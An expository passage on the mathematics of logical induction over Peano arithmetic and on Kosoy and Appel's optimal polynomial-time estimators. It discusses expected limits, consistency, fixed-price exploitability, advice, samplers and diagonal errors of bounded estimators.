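The definition of expected values poses another problem, because it requires the axioms to prove that a description fits exactly one number. The usual proof that prices converge assumes that the axioms are consistent. If Peano arithmetic (PA) were inconsistent, the list of theorems would eventually contain a contradiction, no plausible world would remain, and the logical induction criterion would no longer restrict the prices. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot use this proof to show that P∞(φ) exists.

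### Garrabrant's question

In September 2016, Garrabrant asked whether there is a logical inductor over PA that satisfies two conditions for every sentence φ:

- PA proves that P∞(φ) exists and lies between 0 and 1.
- Eₙ[P∞(φ)] ≈ Pₙ(φ), with a gap that shrinks to zero.

Since Pₙ(φ) itself tends to P∞(φ), the second condition requires the inductor's expectation of its limit to converge to that limit.

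The first condition is easy to meet on its own. Garrabrant modifies the standard algorithm so that if it ever finds a contradiction in the list of theorems, it sets every probability to 0 forever. PA is consistent, so this never happens and the probabilities are unchanged. But the modification lets PA prove that the limit exists. If PA is consistent, the usual proof of convergence works, and if PA is inconsistent, every probability is 0 from some day onwards, so the limit is 0.

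The second condition then fails even for a tautology such as "0 = 0 or 0 ≠ 0". The inductor's probability for the tautology tends to 1, but PA proves only that the limit is 1 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The inductor's expectation of this limit therefore tends to c, its limiting probability that PA is consistent, which is less than 1 for reasons given below. If c is 0.8, the inductor will eventually be almost certain of the tautology while expecting its own limiting probability for it to be about 0.8.

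The same error affects the digits of π. Suppose the digits remain unpredictable even to a reasoner that takes PA's consistency for granted. Let φₙ be the claim that the Ack(n,n)-th digit is a 7. The inductor gives φₙ a probability of about 0.1. It thinks the limiting price will be 1 only if the digit is a 7 and PA is consistent, so its expectation of that price is about 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

A different default value would not help. If the clause set every price to 1, the expectation would be right for tautologies but wrong for contradictions. The price of a contradiction tends to 0, but the inductor's expectation of its limiting price would be 1 − c, or 0.2 in the example.

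### Consistent up to any length

The inductor becomes confident in a limited form of PA's consistency. For any computable function f, such as f(n) = Ack(n,n), the probability it assigns on day n to "no proof of at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA" tends to 1. This follows from provability induction, because each of these statements can be proved in PA by checking every proof up to the given length. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on logical inductors, calls this a "slightly weaker, finitary" form of trust in the deductive process.

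This result is not impressive on its own, because a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would achieve the same. But the inductor also learns to recognise inconsistent theories. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of them, then for large enough n, the inductor is nearly certain by day n that the nth theory is inconsistent, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find.

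Full consistency is the claim that there is no contradiction of any length, and PA neither proves nor refutes it. The price of such an undecidable sentence cannot tend to 0. If it did, a trader with one dollar could spend up to 50 cents on a share when the price fell below 1/2, up to 25 cents on another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. The trader would spend at most its dollar but collect shares without limit. PA never refutes the sentence, so there would always be a plausible world in which every share was worth a dollar, and the trader would exploit the market. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price cannot tend to 1, so c lies strictly between 0 and 1.

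P∞ is therefore certain, for each length, that PA has no contradiction of that length, but not that PA has no contradiction at all. The remaining probability goes to non-standard worlds, where the "proof" of a contradiction has a length greater than any ordinary number. This violates the Gaifman condition, as did the self-describing function of Christiano and his co-authors.

### Attempts at a repair

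A commenter on Garrabrant's post first tried freezing the prices when the program found a contradiction. If PA were inconsistent, the limiting price would then be the price on some later day. By the self-trust theorem, the inductor trusts its later prices, but only on days given by a computable function. For every computable f, the inductor is nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up by day f(n), so the theorem does not cover the day of the freeze.

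The commenter then proposed changing the list of theorems so that if it ever becomes contradictory, the program goes back to the last consistent list. Each day after that, the program adds the alphabetically first sentence that does not conflict with the list by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". PA can prove that this process always works. If PA is consistent, the process lists the theorems of PA as before. If PA is inconsistent, it produces an arbitrary theory that decides every sentence and never contradicts itself by those rules. The prices converge in both cases. Garrabrant had suggested starting with a similar approach.

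The second condition would hold if the inductor became nearly certain that today's price for φ is close to its limit, P∞(φ). The commenter argued that, for any margin, on all but finitely many days PA proves that the day's price is within that margin of the limit. Provability induction would then make the inductor nearly certain of this.

The commenter later marked this step as false. PA proves that the price is outside the margin on only finitely many days, but it may not be able to prove that any particular day is not one of them. For example, suppose PA leaves φ undecided and φ's price settles near 0.5. In a non-standard world where PA is inconsistent, the replacement theory decides φ, so φ's limiting price is 0 or 1, about 0.5 away from today's price. PA cannot rule out such worlds. The zeros and ones might average to 0.5, but the construction does not ensure this. The commenter had a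 modified proof that worked for PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, but concluded that the construction was probably broken.

The same commenter offered a partial result that assumes consistency. Let χ be the sentence "PA is consistent". For every sentence φ and deferral function f:

Eₙ[P_f(n)(φ) | χ] ≈ Pₙ(φ)

So the inductor's expected price for φ on day f(n) is close to today's price, whether it conditions on PA being consistent or on PA being inconsistent. This holds for any computable f.

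The commenter's proof starts from the fact that PA with χ as an extra axiom proves that the prices converge. The commenter infers that, given χ, the expected limit matches both today's price and the expected later price. If this were right, an inductor that assumed consistency would trust P∞. But the inference seems to repeat the earlier mistake. Suppose φ is χ itself. PA with χ as an axiom cannot prove that PA does not refute χ, because it would then be proving its own consistency. In worlds where PA is consistent but refutes χ, the limiting price of χ is 0, while today's price is close to c. Other worlds could offset this difference in the expectation, but the commenter gives no reason why they should.

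The displayed equation is still true, and we can prove it directly, without the limit. As we saw at the start of this section, the inductor becomes nearly certain that its price for φ on day f(n) will be close to today's. It remains nearly certain of this when it supposes χ, because the probability of χ does not shrink to zero.

Garrabrant, who had not thought about the question for very long, wrote in 2016 that it might be easy. By July 2026 nobody had posted an answer under it, and it still appears to be open. The follow-up questions also appear to be open, including whether P∞ has an analogue of the self-trust theorem and whether the second condition would imply it.

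### Reflection by concealment

*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs a limit-computable, coherent function that describes itself correctly, in the sense that it satisfies the probabilistic reflection schema for its own defining formula. The construction has a drawback that shows why Garrabrant's first condition matters. The definition begins with a search for a proof, from the base theory, that the function does not behave in some particular way, such as giving one sentence a probability between 0.2 and 0.3 and another a probability above 0.9. If the search finds such a proof, the function behaves in exactly the way the proof rules out.

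A consistent theory therefore cannot rule out any finite description of the function's behaviour. If it did, it could also prove which behaviour the function would adopt as a result of the search, and the two proofs would contradict each other. This is enough for the fixed-point argument from the 2013 theorem to work.

But the theory then proves almost nothing about the function. It cannot even prove that the function is coherent, because some of the behaviours it allows are incoherent. The post raises the question of whether a reflective function could be coherent over a theory that proves useful facts about it. One commenter doubted that this matters, because as long as the function does not assign probability 1 to falsehoods about itself, we could update it on evidence about its own values. That may be enough for some purposes, but a reasoner that has to wait for such evidence cannot use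 it to estimate a limit in advance.

### The limit is not an inductor

A reasoner that started with P∞, the probabilities that a logical inductor converges to, and never changed them would not be a logical inductor. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a 2018 post by Diffractor, shows that no fixed assignment of probabilities can meet the logical induction criterion.

The proof uses a branching tree of sentences that PA leaves undecided. The first level has two sentences, the second has four and level m has 2ᵐ, and exactly one sentence at each level is true. The prices at each level must add up to $1, or a trader could profit. Level 10, for example, has 1,024 sentences, so at least one of them costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar.

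A trader works through the tree, one sentence a day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back, so its net loss never exceeds a dollar. When it reaches the cheapest sentence at level 10, its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares, which are worth at least 1,024 dollars in a plausible world where that sentence is true. The possible gains grow without limit at deeper levels. The trader therefore exploits the fixed prices. The same plan is risky against an actual inductor, because the price may fall before the trader sells.

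In any one world, the trader is down a dollar on most days and rich only on the occasional day when it holds a cheap sentence that is true in that world. If we always follow the cheaper branch of the tree, we get a single world in which the trader's wealth keeps reaching new highs. But P∞ gives this path probability 0, and no program can list the sentences along it.

Diffractor suggests two ways to weaken the criterion. We could count a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds in which it gains without limit have positive probability, or only if its wealth tends to infinity rather than just spiking. A commenter argued that the second change would not help, because a trader could look for longer and longer conjunctions and spend 1/2ⁿ dollars on the nth once its price was at most 1/2ⁿ. The trader would spend at most a dollar in total and gain at least one share each time, so its wealth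 would tend to infinity in a world where all the conjunctions were true. The commenter also corrected an example in the post that built the tree from statements about the consistency of stronger and stronger theories. Some of these statements imply others, so not every branch is possible. Self-referential sentences can provide a tree in which every branch is possible.

Abram Demski finds the result "puzzling but far from damning", though some readers saw it as a serious problem for logical induction. The result conflicts with the idea that learning should lead towards a state of maximal knowledge, but Demski points out that logical inductors fit this idea in another way, because they trust their future opinions more than their present ones. Demski also describes unpublished work, mostly by Sam Eisenstat, on a weaker criterion that some fixed assignments can meet. As Demski remembers the theorem,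 any method of setting prices that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one.

Demski's assessment seems right. The criterion is mainly useful as a test of how a reasoner learns from a growing list of theorems, and a reasoner with fixed opinions does not learn. However, the result means that "cannot be exploited" is a poor definition of the ideal that an inductor approaches, since the limit can be exploited.

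### What is P∞ an ideal of?

For a sentence that PA proves or refutes, such as φ₄, the choice of inductor makes no difference to P∞. But two inductors may disagree for a long time before they converge. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* gives an example with two inductors over PA, using for each n a sentence equivalent to "the first inductor's price for this sentence on day n is below 1/2". For large n, the first inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n is close to 1/2. The second inductor can't be exploited even by traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices, so its price that day is close to 1 if the sentence is true and close to 0 if it is false.

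Averaging the two inductors to get a more neutral reasoner produces something that is not an inductor. The average's price for the nth sentence is close to 0.75 if the sentence is true and 0.25 if it is false. A trader could buy whenever the price was near 0.75 and sell whenever it was near 0.25, gaining about 25 cents a share. Still, the two inductors eventually agree about each sentence in the sequence, because PA decides them all.

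If PA leaves a sentence undecided, even the limiting prices can differ between logical inductors. For example, we can add a trader to the standard algorithm that buys "PA is consistent" when its price is below 0.97 and sells it when its price is above 0.99. If this trader has a much larger budget than all the others, it keeps the limiting price in that range. A different trader could instead keep it between 0.01 and 0.03. Both versions are logical inductors over PA, and all the calibration and self-trust theorems hold for both. Feedback cannot show which is better, because PA neither proves nor refutes the sentence.

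On undecidable sentences, then, P∞ gives the limiting probabilities of one particular program, which depend on the traders' budgets and weights as well as on the axioms. Unlimited computation gives the program every theorem of PA, but does not determine what probabilities it should assign to sentences that PA leaves open. Clifton's critics objected that an ideal agent is hard to specify, and for these sentences the objection applies to P∞ too. A bounded reasoner has good reason to defer to P∞ about a digit of π, but if it defers about the consistency of PA, it adopts the bias of whoever chose the inductor.

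*Consistent extrapolated beliefs about math?*, a post from 2014, considers a similar ideal for human beliefs. Its author believes more about the whole numbers than standard set theory proves, including that these beliefs are consistent. Suppose a process could fully extrapolate the beliefs into a program that prints every sentence about the whole numbers that the author would accept. The program would define a formal theory, and by Gödel's theorem that theory could not be consistent if it included a statement of its own consistency. The author concludes that it might make sense to give up the belief in consistency now, since the extrapolated beliefs could not include it.

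This is deference to an idealised reasoner whose opinions we know only in part. The author wondered whether probabilities would change the conclusion, and P∞ suggests that they soften it. P∞ gives probability 1 to exactly the theorems of PA, so it gives the consistency of PA a probability below 1, but that probability can still be high, such as 0.8 or 0.98.

A commenter replied that people may believe only that their other beliefs are consistent, which Gödel's theorem allows, and the author accepted that this might be true. A logical inductor can do the same. Conditioning its prices on "PA is consistent" gives a logical inductor over PA plus that sentence as an axiom. In the limit, this inductor assigns probability 1 to the consistency of PA, but a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to the consistency of the enlarged theory.

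## How good can an estimate be within polynomial time?

The logical induction algorithm takes far longer to run than the traders that try to exploit it, so its theorems leave open how well a reasoner can do when it has to answer quickly. In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, Kosoy and Appel (2016) limit the reasoner itself to polynomial time and look for the most accurate estimates possible within that limit.

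Kosoy and Appel begin with an example in which a car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend who is no better at mental arithmetic than you offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6.3% of the numbers near 7.6 million are prime. You can quickly see that 7614829 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Only 4 in 15 numbers pass that test, including every prime above 5, so the probability that it is prime rises to 0.063 × 15/4, or about 24% (Kosoy and Appel, rounding earlier, get 22%). At these odds you should bet that the number is prime, even though it is composite (271 × 28,099).

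### Beating every efficient rival

A problem in this framework consists of a source of questions and a function f. For each size k, the source produces a random question x, and f(x) is the right answer, a number within fixed bounds. For a yes-or-no question, f(x) is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In this section f represents the idealised reasoner, giving the true answers at first and later the opinions of a stronger reasoner.

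An estimator P is a program that reads the question, may toss coins, and outputs a number within a time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every rival program R with the same kind of time limit,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(R(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

The averages are taken over the questions of size k and the programs' coin tosses. The margin ε(k) may differ from rival to rival, but it must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other such power. Without a margin, no estimator could be optimal for any hard problem, because a rival can always include a table of the right answers for the first few sizes.

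When we score estimates by squared error, the best estimate is an average. If all we can learn about a die roll is whether the number is even, our best estimates of the number are 4 for even and 3 for odd, the averages of the two groups. An optimal estimator plays the role of these averages when we can learn whatever a polynomial-time program can work out from the question.

### A bit that nobody can predict

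The number plate example does not quite fit this definition, because a polynomial-time program can test whether a number is prime. An optimal estimator would therefore have almost no error. Kosoy and Appel suggest handling such cases with a stricter limit, such as allowing only very fast parallel computation.

An example that does fit uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most computer scientists believe such functions exist, but no one has proved it. Let g be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. We draw two strings of k binary digits, x and y, and give the estimator g(x) and y but not x. The right answer is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the places where y has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, then y has 1s in the second and third places, where x has 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.

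A theorem of Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin implies that no efficient program can guess this bit correctly noticeably more than half the time. The constant estimate 1/2, which has an average squared error of 1/4, is therefore optimal. Suppose another efficient program's estimates had an average squared error of 0.24. We could turn each estimate into a guess by tossing a coin that comes up 1 with the estimated probability. These guesses would be wrong at most √0.24, or about 49%, of the time, so they would be right at least 51% of the time, which contradicts the theorem.

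The value 1/2 depends on what the estimator is given. If it is also given x, it can count the 1s and get the same bit right every time.

A quick test can also settle part of a problem. If we add a visible coin toss v to the question and make the answer 1 only when both v and the hidden bit are 1, a quarter of the answers are 1. The constant estimate 1/4 then has an error of 3/16. An estimator that uses v can give 0 when v is 0 and 1/2 when v is 1, which lowers the error to 1/8. No efficient program can do noticeably better. Testing a number plate for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 works in the same way. For plates near 7.6 million, it lowers the expected squared error from about 0.059 to 0.048.

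### Errors that no efficient test can find

If an estimator has avoidable error, some efficient test can detect it. Kosoy and Appel turn this into a second definition. For every bounded test S that a program can efficiently compute from the question and the estimate,

E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x, P(x))] ≈ 0

where ≈ allows a negligible difference. This is the orthogonality form of the definition. The name comes from geometry, where the line from a point to the nearest point on a plane is perpendicular to the plane.

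For example, the constant estimate 1/4 fails this condition in the problem with the visible coin. Let S be 1 when v is 1 and −1 when v is 0. The estimate is on average 1/4 too low when v is 1 and 1/4 too high when v is 0, so the average product of S and the error (the estimate minus the true value) is −1/4. Subtracting −1/4 × S from the estimate gives the optimal estimator, which is 1/2 when v is 1 and 0 when v is 0.

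If S lies between −1 and 1 and the average product of S and the estimator's error is c, subtracting c × S from the estimate lowers the mean squared error by at least c². An estimator whose mean squared error is within ε of the best possible can therefore leave an average product of at most about √ε. This argument compares the estimator with one that uses an approximate value of c for each size, and Kosoy and Appel assume a small amount of outside information to supply that value. The converse, that any estimator that passes every test is optimal, doesn't require this information.

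Calibration follows if we choose S to be 1 when the estimate is between 0.7 and 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The errors on the selected questions must then nearly cancel, so the proportion of them with the answer yes is in or close to this range. If the range contains a fraction α of all questions, the proportion can miss it by about √(ε/α). With ε at one in a million, this bound is 0.01 when the range contains 1% of the questions, but it rises to 1, and so guarantees nothing, when the range contains one question in a million.

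The same argument applies to bets. Let S be 1 when the estimate is above 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Someone who pays 30 cents, on each question where S is 1, for a ticket that pays one dollar if the answer is yes will lose at most a negligible amount on average. This is close to Total Trust, which required our estimate to be at least t once we learn that the expert's estimate is at least t. The argument works even with a sharp threshold because the right answers do not depend on the estimates.

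### Sums, products and conditions

Two efficient estimators, P₁ and P₂, must nearly agree if both pass every efficient test. Their difference, P₁ − P₂, is itself an efficient test, so each estimator's error multiplied by P₁ − P₂ averages to about zero. Subtracting one average from the other shows that (P₁ − P₂)² also averages to about zero. The two estimators may still disagree about rare questions.

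This uniqueness theorem deals with the earlier example of two large primes, where a reasoner gave probabilities of 0.25 and 0.3 to equivalent claims about their last digits. Equivalent claims are either both true or both false, so optimal estimators must give them nearly the same probability on average.

If P₁ passes every test for f₁ and P₂ passes every test for f₂, then P₁ + P₂ passes every test for f₁ + f₂, because the errors add. So if we estimate the probability of each of the ten possible values of a digit, the estimates must sum to nearly 1.

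Multiplying estimates requires a form of independence. Kosoy and Appel prove that P₁ × P₂ is optimal for f₁ × f₂ when f₁ depends on only one part of the question and a program can efficiently generate the rest of the question, and its answer under f₂, from that part. The estimator then gains no information about f₁ from learning f₂ that it could not have produced itself. Two hidden bits from separate draws satisfy this condition, so the probability that both are 1 is 1/4. If both factors are the same hidden bit, the condition fails and the right estimate is 1/2.

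We can estimate f given a condition L by dividing the estimate for "f and L" by the estimate for L. The result is optimal for questions drawn only from those where L holds, but the permitted error grows as L becomes rarer. If L holds for 1% of the questions, the permitted error is a hundred times as large.

The condition can even be false. If a fast program gives the right value of f whenever L is true, and the estimate for L never gets close to 0, the conditional estimate will nearly match the program's output on average, including on questions where L is false. MIRI's summary *New paper*, most of whose content Kosoy provided, explains that a reasoner can condition on falsehoods only while it lacks the computing power to recognise them. A coherent reasoner that has refuted L gives it probability 0, so it cannot calculate the conditional probability by division.

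### Help computed in advance

None of this guarantees that an optimal estimator exists. The most general existence theorem needs advice, which is a string given to the estimator along with the question. The string is the same for all questions of a given size, and it can contain any result, including one that no program could compute. Kosoy and Appel suggest thinking of computable advice as a long calculation done beforehand, after which the estimator can answer each question quickly.

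The digits of π show why advice is hard to avoid. Suppose the only question of each size n is whether the Ack(n,n)-th digit is a 7. A rival that always answers 0 has no error when the digit is not a 7, so an optimal estimate must then be close to 0. Likewise, a rival that always answers 1 forces an optimal estimate to be close to 1 when the digit is a 7. From some size onwards, an optimal estimator must therefore be nearly right about every digit. If no efficient program can do that, no optimal estimator exists without advice, and the sensible estimate of 0.1 is not optimal in this sense. One bit of advice for each size is enough, because that bit can be the answer.

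To make 0.1 optimal, we have to ask about many digits at each size. Suppose a question of size k asks whether the digit at a random position among the first 2ᵏ digits of π is a 7. A short advice string cannot store all 2ᵏ answers. If a tenth of the digits are 7s and no efficient program can find a useful pattern in them, 0.1 is optimal, with an error of 0.09.

Kosoy and Appel prove that every problem has an optimal estimator of a weaker kind if the advice may grow with the logarithm of the time allowed. They introduce a separate time limit j. The advice names the short program with the lowest average error when run for j steps, and the estimator runs that program.

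A rival that takes j² steps might still do better at some time limits, but not at most of them. For yes-or-no questions, the constant estimate 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4, so if we keep squaring the time limit, the best possible error can fall by 0.01 or more at most 25 times. The theorem allows for these exceptions by replacing the negligible margin with one that only has to be small on a suitable average over time limits. This standard is loose enough that a problem that takes k^(log k) steps, more than any polynomial, still counts as one that the estimator can answer with complete certainty.

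Optimal estimators that use no advice are known to exist only in what MIRI calls "some very special cases". Kosoy and Appel discuss a general class of random puzzles in which a program checks proposed solutions and the question is whether any solution exists. They think an optimal estimator without advice is unlikely to exist for this class, and they leave open whether a fixed amount of advice would be enough.

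### Learning from questions with known answers

Some special cases without advice are still quite broad. Kosoy and Appel compare them to an exam whose examiner knows the answers but is no better than the candidates at finding them. With the hidden bit, for example, a program can choose x and y first and then compute both the question and its answer, although nobody can quickly find the answer from the question.

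A program that produces questions and answers in this way is a sampler. Its questions must follow nearly the same distribution as the real ones, and its answers to a given question x must average nearly f(x), though each answer may be noisy. If f(x) is 0.3, for example, the sampler may answer 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. This noise adds the same expected amount, 0.21, to every program's squared error on that question, so it does not affect how the programs compare.

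When a sampler exists, an estimator can find a good program by trial. It lists all programs up to a certain length, runs each one on sampled questions, picks the one with the smallest total squared error, and then runs that program on the real question. The estimator needs no advice if the sampler needs none. The resulting estimator is optimal in the same weaker sense as before.

The method is efficient in theory but not in practice. For yes-or-no questions and a limit of a million steps, it tries about a million programs on 722 sampled questions each, which can take about 8 × 10¹⁴ steps. These programs have at most 19 bits, too few for anything elaborate. The method tries 100-bit programs only when the limit reaches about 10³⁰ steps.

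### Estimating a stronger reasoner

Since f can take any values within fixed bounds, it can also be the output of a stronger probability module. Let Q(x) be the probability that this module, given far more time, assigns to the answer yes, and let T(x) be the true answer, 1 or 0. For any test S,

E[(P − T) × S] = E[(P − Q) × S] + E[(Q − T) × S]

If the stronger module's errors pass every efficient test, the last term is nearly zero. P then passes every efficient test as an estimate of Q exactly when it passes every efficient test as an estimate of T. By the uniqueness theorem, the best efficient estimate of Q, the module's estimate, is nearly the same as the best efficient estimate of T, the truth. This is the central equation P(φ) = E[Q(φ)] for a reasoner with a polynomial time limit. The module's errors pass every efficient test if the module satisfies the orthogonality form for a larger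 time limit, because that form includes the efficient tests as well as slower ones.

The condition fails if the module has a bias that a quick program could detect. For example, if the module always gives the hidden bit a probability of 0.7, the best estimate of its output is 0.7, but the best estimate of the bit is 0.5. A reasoner that has sampled true answers should use those instead of copying the module's output.

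Sampling the module's opinions is harder than sampling true answers, because the reasoner does not have time to run the module on each sampled question. It might be able to construct questions for which it already knows the module's output, as with the hidden bit, or it might have a store of results from earlier runs. Such a store counts as advice, and its questions must resemble the ones the reasoner will face. A store built only from easy questions is a poor guide to hard ones.

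True answers cannot directly replace the module's probabilities in the definition of a sampler. If the module assigns probability 0.9 to a true claim, the true answer is 1 every time that claim comes up, so the answers do not average 0.9. But the argument above shows that true answers still lead to the right estimator if the module passes every efficient test.

### Predictors that refer to one another

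Predicting another reasoner becomes circular if that reasoner is also predicting us. Kosoy and Appel mention further results, left out of their paper, on "reflective" systems of optimal estimators, in which the right answers depend on the estimators themselves. They compare these systems to reflective oracles, except that the players have limited computing power.

Each computation in such a system has its own source of questions and can read the programs that predict it and the other computations. There is one predictor program for each computation, question size and time limit. The existence theorem requires each answer to depend continuously on this whole collection of programs. Because programs are discrete, this means that finitely many of them determine the answer to any desired accuracy. An answer can therefore depend on what a predictor with a million-step limit outputs, but not on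 the value that the predictions approach as the time limit grows, because no finite set of programs determines that value.

Suppose the right answer is 1 if the predictor's own estimate is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and estimates come in whole hundredths. No single estimate is accurate, since 0.79 makes the answer 1 and 0.80 makes it 0. But the advice can be random. If it selects 0.79 with probability 0.795 and 0.80 otherwise, the average answer is 0.795, and both estimates are as close to this average as a whole hundredth can be.

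The general proof uses the same idea. We start with a probability distribution over short programs for every place in the system, and compute the average answers these distributions would produce. For each place, we then find the distributions that would predict those answers with the least squared error. Any mixture of two such distributions is equally good, so the set of best distributions is convex. The infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives a fixed point, where the selected programs are the best short programs for predicting the answers they themselves produce.

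Random advice makes the mixtures possible, but ordinary advice is enough for a system with finitely many computations if the answers change with the estimates at a suitably bounded rate. For example, if the answer falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the estimate rises from 0.79 to 0.81, the single estimate 27/34 (about 0.794) produces an answer of exactly 27/34.

With a sharp threshold, the predictor is accurate only on average over its advice. If the advice selects an estimate of 0.79, the answer is 1, so the estimate is off by 0.21. A logical inductor's price of about 0.8 for a sentence of this kind has the same limitation.

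### Compared with logical induction

According to MIRI, the two frameworks approach the same kind of reasoning from different angles, and optimal estimators put more weight on efficiency.

| | Optimal polynomial-time estimator | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Average squared error, compared with every efficient rival | Money that efficient traders can win |
| Source of questions | A given distribution for each size | Every sentence of a formal language |
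| Time allowed | Polynomial, the same as for its rivals | Any computable amount, and far more than its traders in the known algorithm |
| Advice | Needed in general, but not with an advice-free sampler | None |
| Self-reference | Systems of mutual predictors exist, with random advice in general | One program learns its current prices and comes to trust its later ones |

The largest difference is in where the questions come from. If the digits look random to efficient traders, a logical inductor learns to assign φₙ a probability of about 0.1, even though there is only one such claim for each n. It can do this because a trader has to make its profit over many days. An optimal estimator has to match rival estimators at each large size separately, so 0.1 can be optimal only if there are many questions of the same size.

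In return, an optimal estimator's calibration is more informative than a logical inductor's. It is an average over all the questions of one size, so it does not depend on the order in which the answers arrive. A logical inductor can have sound probabilities and still have a terrible record on most days, as the clusters of claims about single digits showed. But both guarantees hold only in the long run, and changing an optimal estimator's answers at any finite number of sizes would leave it optimal.

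The results on self-reference also differ in whether they provide an algorithm. Anyone could in principle write down and run the logical induction algorithm, but the existence proof for systems of mutual predictors gets the advice from a fixed point and gives no way to compute it.

Kosoy and Appel doubt that every mathematical sentence should have a probability. They contrast a bet about a number plate, which we can settle in a known amount of time, with two mathematical claims. The first is that there are no odd perfect numbers, and nobody can say in advance how long it would take to find a proof or a counterexample. The second is the continuum hypothesis, which standard set theory neither proves nor refutes. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to both claims. But its limiting probability for an undecidable sentence can depend on its traders' budgets, which supports Kosoy and Appel's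 caution about such sentences.

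## Which errors can no bounded estimator avoid?

An optimal polynomial-time estimator is the best efficient estimator for a source of questions that we fix in advance. If we choose the question after choosing the estimator, we can force a large error. In the first part of this section, the idealised reasoner is any reasoner with enough time to run the estimator and see its output.

Let A be a deterministic estimator with a fixed time limit, and let φ be the claim that A's estimate for φ is below 1/2. The idealised reasoner runs A on φ and compares the result with 1/2, so its probability for φ is 0 or 1. If A's estimate is 1/2 or more, φ is false and the estimate is at least 1/2 too high. If A's estimate is below 1/2, φ is true and the estimate is more than 1/2 too low. A therefore always misses by at least 1/2, and its best answer is exactly 1/2. Other thresholds force a smaller error. If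 φ is instead the claim that A's estimate for φ is below 0.8, A can answer 0.79 and miss by only 0.21.

Settling the claim φ takes only slightly more time than A uses. But we can't fix A by giving it that extra time, or by storing the answer to φ in a table, because the changed program is a new estimator with its own version of φ.

Suppose the only question of each size k is a claim of this kind about A. A rival estimator can run A, compare the result with 1/2 and answer without error in polynomial time. The rival is therefore optimal for these questions, and A is not. This argument rules out a single deterministic estimator that is optimal for every source of questions, but each source may still have its own optimal estimator.

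### Tossing coins does not help

If A uses coin tosses, its estimate can vary from run to run, so we let φ be the claim that A's average estimate for φ is below 1/2. The idealised reasoner calculates this average, m, by going through every possible sequence of tosses.

If m is at least 1/2, φ is false and A's average error is m. If m is below 1/2, φ is true and A's average error is 1 − m. In both cases the average error is again at least 1/2, so the average squared error is at least 1/4, and any variation between runs adds to it.

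Randomising worked for the reflective oracle because either answer is acceptable when a probability equals the threshold. Here only one answer is correct in that case, because φ is false if m is exactly 1/2. The coin tosses do make φ harder for others to settle. With 100 tosses, there are about 10³⁰ sequences to check. If A outputs only 0 or 1 and m is within a millionth of 1/2, estimating m even to within about a millionth takes about 250 billion runs.

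### Calibration without accuracy

An estimator can be wrong about every claim in a sequence and still be calibrated. For each n, let φₙ be the claim that estimator A's estimate for φₙ is below 1/2. If A answers 0.49 when n is odd and 0.5 when n is even, the odd-numbered claims are true and the even-numbered ones are false. Half of the claims with estimates between 0.45 and 0.55 are then true, so A is calibrated on that group, although every estimate is off by about 1/2.

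A finer test would expose A, because the claims at 0.49 are all true and the claims at 0.5 are all false. A logical inductor is safer because its traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so a tiny difference in price can't change the orders sharply.

A logical inductor's price for χₙ, the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8", approaches 0.8 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches the threshold for every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1, and call this result paradox resistance.

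Suppose that p is 0.8 and the price keeps falling to 0.7. On each of those days χₙ is true, so a trader can pay 70 cents for a share that will be worth a dollar. If the price keeps rising to 0.9, χₙ is false on those days, and the trader can sell a worthless share for 90 cents. The trader can keep its strategy continuous by phasing in its orders as the price moves away from 0.8. If it held one open share at a time, the trader would exploit the market, so the price cannot keep straying from 0.8.

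This theorem about the price's distance from p is consistent with the diagonal argument, which concerns the price's distance from the truth. When p is 1/2, the price approaches 1/2 and so does its error, which is the smallest error possible. When p is 0.8 and 80% of the sentences are true, the average squared error approaches 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Forecasting 80% for events that happen 80% of the time, and that nobody can predict any better, gives the same average squared error.

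The central equation also still holds. On a late enough day, the inductor can recompute its day-n price for χₙ exactly and move its current price for χₙ close to 0 or 1. On day n, its expected value for that later price is about p, so its estimate of the later price is unbiased by its own standards, even though the day-n price has to be wrong.

### Errors with other causes

An estimator with slightly more time than A can avoid A's diagonal error. Other questions are hard for every efficient estimator, and the best estimate for these is the base rate, as with the hidden bit in the previous section. Only more computing time reduces this kind of error, although errors on single claims may cancel when the estimates are added together.

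*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is a billion. Numbers of this size have more than 400 million digits, and about one in a billion is prime, so the range should contain about 1,000 primes. We can be quite confident that it contains between 500 and 2,000, though proving this might take an infeasible brute-force search. If the primes are scattered like independent random events, an estimate of 1,000 will typically be off by about 32, or 3%. The estimate is still almost no help in deciding whether a particular number in the range is prime.

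Base rates also fail when someone who knows the idealised answers selects the questions. Suppose a person who has computed a long stretch of π asks only about positions that contain a 7. An estimator that gives each position a 0.1 probability of containing a 7 will be off by 0.9 every time, even if it is well calibrated on random positions. If we know that one question in ten comes from this person and the rest are about random positions, we should raise our estimate to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. That restores calibration over all the questions, but we still can't tell which ones the person selected.

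In their number plate example, Kosoy and Appel suppose that the friend is unlikely to have seen the car before. Otherwise, the friend could have already factored the number and offered the bet only if the number was composite, which would make the estimate of 24% worthless.

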